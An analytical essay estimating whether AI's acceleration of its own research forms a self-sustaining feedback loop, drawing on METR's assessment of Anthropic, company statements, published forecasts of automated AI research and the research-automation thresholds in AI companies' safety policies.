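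New methods can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People can invent such a method without much help from AI.

Giving AI researchers more chips also counts as an outside input. For example, OpenAI raised the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference 100-fold. This added a great deal of AI labour very quickly, but OpenAI did it by reallocating compute. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less, and OpenAI can't raise it 100-fold again once it is above 1 percent.

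### Around the loop once

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by following an improvement around the loop. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, and multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop:

loop strength = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

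Above 1, progress accelerates with outside inputs held fixed. Below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

The first term is r, the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. They base the efficiency figure on a 2024 estimate and the effort figure on the growth of staff and chips, which have each increased about threefold a year.

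For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. When they express capability as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is about 6.5.

The middle term is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15 percent more productive.

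Nobody has measured this effect well. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity, grew from 1 (no gain) to 4 over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 percent. As a continuous rate, that is 0.087, so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

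At this strength, doubling research effort would double efficiency, add 4.5 points to the index and raise research effort by another 48 percent. The next round would add about 25 percent, and the one after that even less. Together with the first doubling, all the rounds would raise effort about fivefold. The loop would reach the threshold only if the uplift over 16 points had been nearly twelvefold.

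### Which inputs are guesses

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the uplift grew from nothing to twofold over the first 12 points and from twofold to fourfold over the last 4, the average would still be 0.087, but the loop's strength would have risen from 0.38 in the first period to 1.13 in the second, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's score with an uplift that staff reported for a different model, Mythos Preview.

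The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency matters just as much. This table varies only that rate, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and keeps the fourfold uplift and the threefold growth in research effort.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.21 |
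| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining, the value they use | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold a year | All of model development | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold a year | All of model development | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The loop would pass the threshold if efficiency grew about sevenfold a year, which is within the range of published estimates.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because no laboratory publishes how it splits its research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Effort is probably now growing more than threefold a year because of the surge in coding inference. Cunningham and colleagues keep the older figure partly because their estimate of efficiency growth also dates from before the surge.

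The 6.5 comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. If many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, they will add less to capability in a laboratory with fixed compute, and the loop will be weaker than calculated.

### How much faster AI makes researchers

The fourfold uplift is probably too high. It comes from an informal survey and describes people's own work, while research effort also includes compute for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that the respondents were likely the heaviest users of AI. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the real gain in labour productivity was about 1.6-fold, and calculates that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2-fold. With 1.6 instead of 4, the calibration gives a loop strength of 0.19 rather than 0.56.

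The best-known reason to distrust such reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks from their own projects when they used AI tools. Todd notes that engineers in METR's research greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current productivity, because the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent and the tools were far weaker than those of late 2026.

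In February 2026, METR (2026) reported some evidence of a speed-up in a later study that included some of the same developers, but it considered the data very weak evidence of the size of the change. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. So the trial's original result is out of date, but no equally strong result has replaced it.

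Surveys have become more careful. In May, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work. An engineer who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of five works five times as fast but adds little value if nobody needed the dashboard. The respondents reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below the 4x gain at Anthropic, although Anthropic's staff may also have better models and use them more.

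In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tries to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. One standard economic model then implies that each researcher's output rose about 2.8-fold (8^0.5). Every model he considers implies that it more than doubled.

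The result depends heavily on what the extra code is worth. If eight times as much code is worth only twice as much, the same model gives an uplift of 1.4. One commenter on Kwa's post describes using AI to test many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the calibration, the loop reaches the threshold if research effort doubles within 4.5 points on the index. The loop would have passed it if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart and the reports were accurate and described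 research effort as a whole. But METR considers the reports very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figures came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR also had evidence that didn't depend on how productive people felt. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a combined time equivalent to about two and a half full-time positions. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI agent use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work but had free use of Anthropic's models.

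The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

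Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. After considering the rest of the evidence, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

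METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, and without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. This counts against Todd's suggestion in the spring that an unusually large training run might explain the jump in Anthropic's scores. Training compute and the compute for AI agents were both still growing, though, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if they stopped growing.

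Todd's other suggestion, that Anthropic was catching up after a slow start, is harder to dismiss. METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because progress was unusually slow in 2023–2025 and partly because the index favours tasks with checkable answers. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated the practical effect of better models.

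Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up the work by assisting people and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, which is relevant to the bottlenecks described in the previous section. Its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

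Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defends the redactions on commercial grounds and because of the risk of speeding up other developers, but accepts that they make METR's work harder to check.

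### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviewed a public report in which Anthropic argued, in February 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It thought Anthropic's staff survey showed little, because the survey was small, offered only coarse answers and counted one missing response as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

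This objection became more relevant in August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

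METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. A factor of 1.97 is technically below 2, but readers of the public report could not have known how close it was to 2.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

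The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. By that he meant AI that helps build its successors.

The two statements can both be true. If r is 1, research effort has to triple every year just to keep efficiency tripling. If new staff and chips only double it, AI has to supply another 50 percent every year to maintain the pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains even though progress would not visibly accelerate. AI's contribution may also have grown during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have described it generously. Neither statement breaks research effort down into people, chips and AI labour, which would help to settle this.

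The contrast with Anthropic may be real, since companies use AI differently and METR found less acceleration when it included other developers' models. But each company measures progress with its own index, and a speed-up on checkable coding tasks could show up clearly on Anthropic's index but barely on one that gives more weight to other skills.

### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

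Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, argues on the blog Noahpinion that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not cause runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, his estimate puts the loop strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues.

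Part of Naam's case is that AI does worse at real research than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data, its models completed, without human help, 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were about 15 minutes long. Extrapolating from benchmarks puts that limit at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

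These figures are better evidence about autonomy than about the strength of the feedback. An assistant that fails one task in five can still save a researcher hours every day, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to this kind of help. AI can also contribute to research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

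METR's finding is another test of Naam's estimate. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, it must have raised research effort at least 1.7-fold, or about threefold if λ is 0.5 because of duplicated work. Spreading that increase over the 16 points in the calibration gives an average loop strength of 0.22 to 0.44. The models METR examined presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average. But much of the speed-up is recent, so the current strength may be above the average.

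| Basis | Loop strength | Times too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| The same calculation with a 1.6-fold uplift | 0.19 | 5 |
| AI's part of the speed-up that METR found | 0.22–0.44 | 2–5 |
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 5–10 |

Naam's estimate fits Greenblatt's lower figure for the uplift in the spring of 2026 but is harder to reconcile with METR's results from the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. All the estimates in the table are below 1, but the first three use the same index and assume that r is 1, so those three could all be wrong in the same direction.

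Even if Naam is right about the present, the loop could strengthen several-fold as AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how to estimate the middle term from spending instead of surveys. If a laboratory divides its budget well, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1 percent times the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more point on the index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour.

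If a tenth of the research budget is spent on running AI, the middle term is 0.015 to 0.03 and the loop's strength is about 0.1 to 0.2, the same range as Naam's. If half is spent on running AI and the rest on experiments and people, the strength is about 0.5 to 1. It could approach 2 only if almost the whole budget were spent on running AI, leaving very little for experiments.

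## Which of the three claims forecasts and company thresholds are about

A feedback loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold in a few years, and many people have forecast when this or something similar will happen. Forecasts that share a phrase such as "automated AI R&D" can be about different events. One may come true when a model gains an ability, another only when a company uses AI to do research, and another only when progress speeds up. Cotra warns on Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

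### Clark's 60 percent

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance of automated AI research at about 60 percent by the end of 2028, and at 30 percent for 2027. He first describes the event as "no-human-involved AI R&D" happening, which suggests research done without people. But he then explains it as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end as a frontier model that "is able to" train one. A model could have that ability while its developer still had people do the research, so the forecast is mainly about ability. Clark doesn't specify a cost limit or how good the successor has to be, so his event is also easier to meet than automatability at equal cost.

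Clark's forecast also doesn't require faster progress. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but he bets that even fairly uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly. A company that relied only on such a model might progress more slowly than it does with its current staff.

Some Import AI commenters noticed these gaps. One wrote that cost, unions, the media and the public might keep AI from replacing people even if it could. Another argued that fully autonomous AI has to compete with teams of people who can use the same AI. A third thought 60 percent was about right if engineering speed is the bottleneck, but high if the hard part is knowing which experiment to run. Clark agreed in his replies that there is little evidence so far of AI contributing paradigm-shifting insights.

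Several other forecasts and goals also concern ability. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These probably extend the trend in how long a task AI can complete. If so, they don't predict that companies will hand the projects over to AI. Clark quotes OpenAI's aim of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and The Indian Express reports that the company hopes to have a model by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

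### The survey with two dates

In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites these medians as evidence that experts are far from a consensus.

Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the 69 years between the two dates don't measure how long adoption would take. The gap is also logically inconsistent, since machines that could do every task could also do every job. It mostly shows how much the wording affects the answers. The AI Futures Project points out that the answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at which it reached a given probability.

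Both dates also cover all human work, including jobs that need robots. AI research is mostly digital, so it could become automatable decades before either date.

### Dates for AI in use

Cotra's median for research parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, is early 2030. Ryan Greenblatt reports it in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, along with her median of mid-2032 for parity in producing AI, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories. Demonstrating that AI can do research isn't enough for research parity, because losing AI that nobody uses wouldn't slow progress. Even at parity, though, people may still do a good deal of the research.

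Cotra's other research milestones are closer to claims about ability. She expects adequacy, when AI could barely manage research without people, within a couple of years. Parity would follow a couple of years later, and supremacy, when human involvement only hinders the research, within another year. That one-year gap depends on a prediction about pace. She thinks AI at parity would amount to millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, and progress would accelerate massively. Someone who doubts this could accept her date for parity and still expect supremacy much later.

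Greenblatt's median for research parity is early 2031, with a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028. He gives full automation about a 26 percent chance by the same date. Full automation here means that a company could fire everyone working on AI research and slow down by only about 5 percent. Despite its name, the term describes what a company could do, even if the company keeps those people.

The stricter definition lowers Greenblatt's probability by only four points. His change of mind early in 2026 had a bigger effect, since he had previously put full automation by the end of 2028 at around 15 percent. His forecasts mostly leave out aggressive policies to slow AI development, such as the 60- to 90-day waiting periods that Amodei wants.

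The AI Futures Project has a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone requires parity only in coding, so a company could reach it while still employing every engineer and having people choose every experiment.

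Part of Kokotajlo's shift came from changing what he required of an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 131 days, as in METR's data, that change alone brings the date forward by about seven months.

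### Subtracting one date from another

Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's is an unreliable way to estimate the time between them. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts in every important field of research are about 3.5 years apart. Yet if parity comes before 2035, his median for the time between the two events is only about 1.75 years.

Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median time to finish the first stage is one year. There is only a 36 percent chance that both stages take one year, so the median time to finish the whole project is eleven years. Subtracting the first median from the second gives ten years for the second stage, although that stage will probably take one. The difference is so large because the median for the whole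 project reflects the chance of a long delay at either stage.

Subtracting Kokotajlo's date for coding from Cotra's date for parity would be even worse, because part of the difference would come from disagreement between the two forecasters.

### Forecasts of a faster pace

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked about pace. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. Davidson and Houlden put the recent growth of effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, so tripling that pace would mean thousandfold growth a year.

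This could happen without AI doing all the research, and extra chips could supply some of the growth. A single jump to a new steady pace would also be enough.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate pace, but they give no date. They put the chance of more than three years of progress within one year at 60 percent, and of more than ten years of progress at 20 percent. For the same progress within four months, their estimates are about 40 and 10 percent. In all four cases, they assume that research is already fully automated, that compute is fixed, and that the company never pauses to let people understand the results, check safety or assess legal risk.

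The standard is higher than it sounds because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute and half to software. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore means six years of software progress at the old rate.

Their 60 percent doesn't necessarily conflict with the experts' 20 percent. An expert who saw a one-in-three chance of full automation in time, and a 60 percent chance of a threefold speed-up after that, would arrive at 20 percent. With the same 60 percent, a superforecaster who put full automation at 13 percent would arrive at 8 percent. Both results would be higher if they included the chance of a threefold speed-up without full automation.

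Chan and colleagues come closest to forecasting self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. But they don't give a probability or date for this outcome.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
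| Clark: AI able to build its successor | End of 2028 | 60% | An ability |
| Greenblatt: people almost dispensable in AI research | End of 2028 | 26% | An ability |
| AI academics: machines able to do every task | 2047 | 50% | An ability |
| AI academics: machines able to do every occupation | 2116 | 50% | An ability |
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | Use of AI for coding |
| Greenblatt: research parity | End of 2028 | 30% | Use of AI in research |
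| Cotra: research parity | Early 2030 | 50% | Use of AI in research |
| METR's pilot study: threefold faster growth | 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | A faster pace |
| Davidson and Houlden: more than three years in one | None | 60% | A faster pace, after full automation |
| Davidson and Houlden: more than ten years in one | None | 20% | A faster pace, after full automation |

None of these forecasts requires acceleration that sustains itself.

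### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies also set thresholds for AI research in their safety policies, and reaching one is supposed to bring stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to reach its threshold.

One threshold is the ability of Anthropic's models to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If an improvement made by a person costs $20,000, an equivalent one from an agent could cost $100,000 and still count. A model could therefore meet the threshold before it could automate research at the same cost as people, and before it had taken over any of their work.

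The other route is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

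Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, or 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 update that doubling researchers' productivity does not meet the threshold. The March 2025 version had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level research, so whether a model has "crossed the threshold" also depends on which version is used.

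In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's figures fit that explanation. METR estimates that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of only about 1.6. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a summary by McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat. Anthropic therefore met its threshold while people were still doing essential research, and before it had clearly observed a doubling.

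The company will also find it hard to tell how much of any later doubling comes from AI, because adding chips would speed up progress too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, which assumes that people are still doing research. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The framework accepts as evidence either a superhuman research-scientist agent, which is an ability, or an improvement as large as that between the company's o1 and o3 models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace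 sustained for several months. A steady fivefold pace would meet the second condition even if progress did not accelerate further.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for the pace of AI development and another for AI's ability to do the work. The acceleration level requires that people have used AI to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The automation level requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. This is close to the claim that AI research is automatable at equal cost, and Google could reach the level without automating any of its research. Google DeepMind's October report of no significant speed-up was evidence about the acceleration level only.

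| Threshold | Research AI must actually do | Must progress be faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: able to replace all researchers | None | No |
| Anthropic: doubled pace | Some, now or in the expected future | No, expecting it is enough |
| OpenAI High | Some, as an assistant | No |
| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research agent | None | No |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Some | Yes |
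| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Some | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: automation | None | No |

A company could reach any of these thresholds without self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's threshold, a doubled pace, comes closest to requiring it because the trend must also point to further acceleration, but the company may still be adding staff and chips.

### One forecast as three questions

Clark's essay opens by predicting that "AI systems are about to start building themselves". On a loose reading, that came true within months. In September, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26 percent of model research and development under human supervision. On a strict reading, the prediction may be many years from coming true. Splitting it into separate questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028, makes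 it testable.

| Claim | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable | Can AI match a frontier company's researchers at equal cost? | Outside evaluators draw 30 unpublished problems from the company's current research. AI and human teams get equal budgets, which include the cost of checking. Judges who don't know which team produced which result find AI's improvements at least as valuable overall. |
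| Automated | Has a frontier company handed all its research to AI? | Auditors with full access to the company's records find that, for six months, nobody has designed, chosen, run or judged an experiment. People may still set the budget and the overall goal. |
| Self-sustaining | Has progress accelerated without more outside inputs? | A research group with fixed staff and chips uses only its own discoveries. It doubles algorithmic efficiency three times in a row, each time at least 10 percent faster than the last. |

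The last test could still mistake a growth spurt for something more durable, but a one-off speed-up would be unlikely to pass it.

Suppose Clark's 60 percent is the answer to the first question and that, if AI can do the research, there is a 50 percent chance that a company hands it all over in time. The 50 percent is probably generous, because half of Clark's probability falls in 2028 itself. That would leave the company less than a year, and the test alone takes six months.

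If full automation has a 50 percent chance of leading to self-sustaining acceleration, the chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. The 50 percent is Forethought's estimate for software alone, although that estimate has no deadline. Acceleration could also begin while people still did some of the work. Assuming a 5 percent chance of this in the other 70 percent of cases adds 3.5 points, which brings the total chance of acceleration to 18.5 percent.

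On these assumptions, quoting Clark's 60 percent as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration overstates it more than threefold. Raising the chance of a complete handover to 90 percent and the chance of acceleration after it to 75 percent brings that probability to only about 43 percent.
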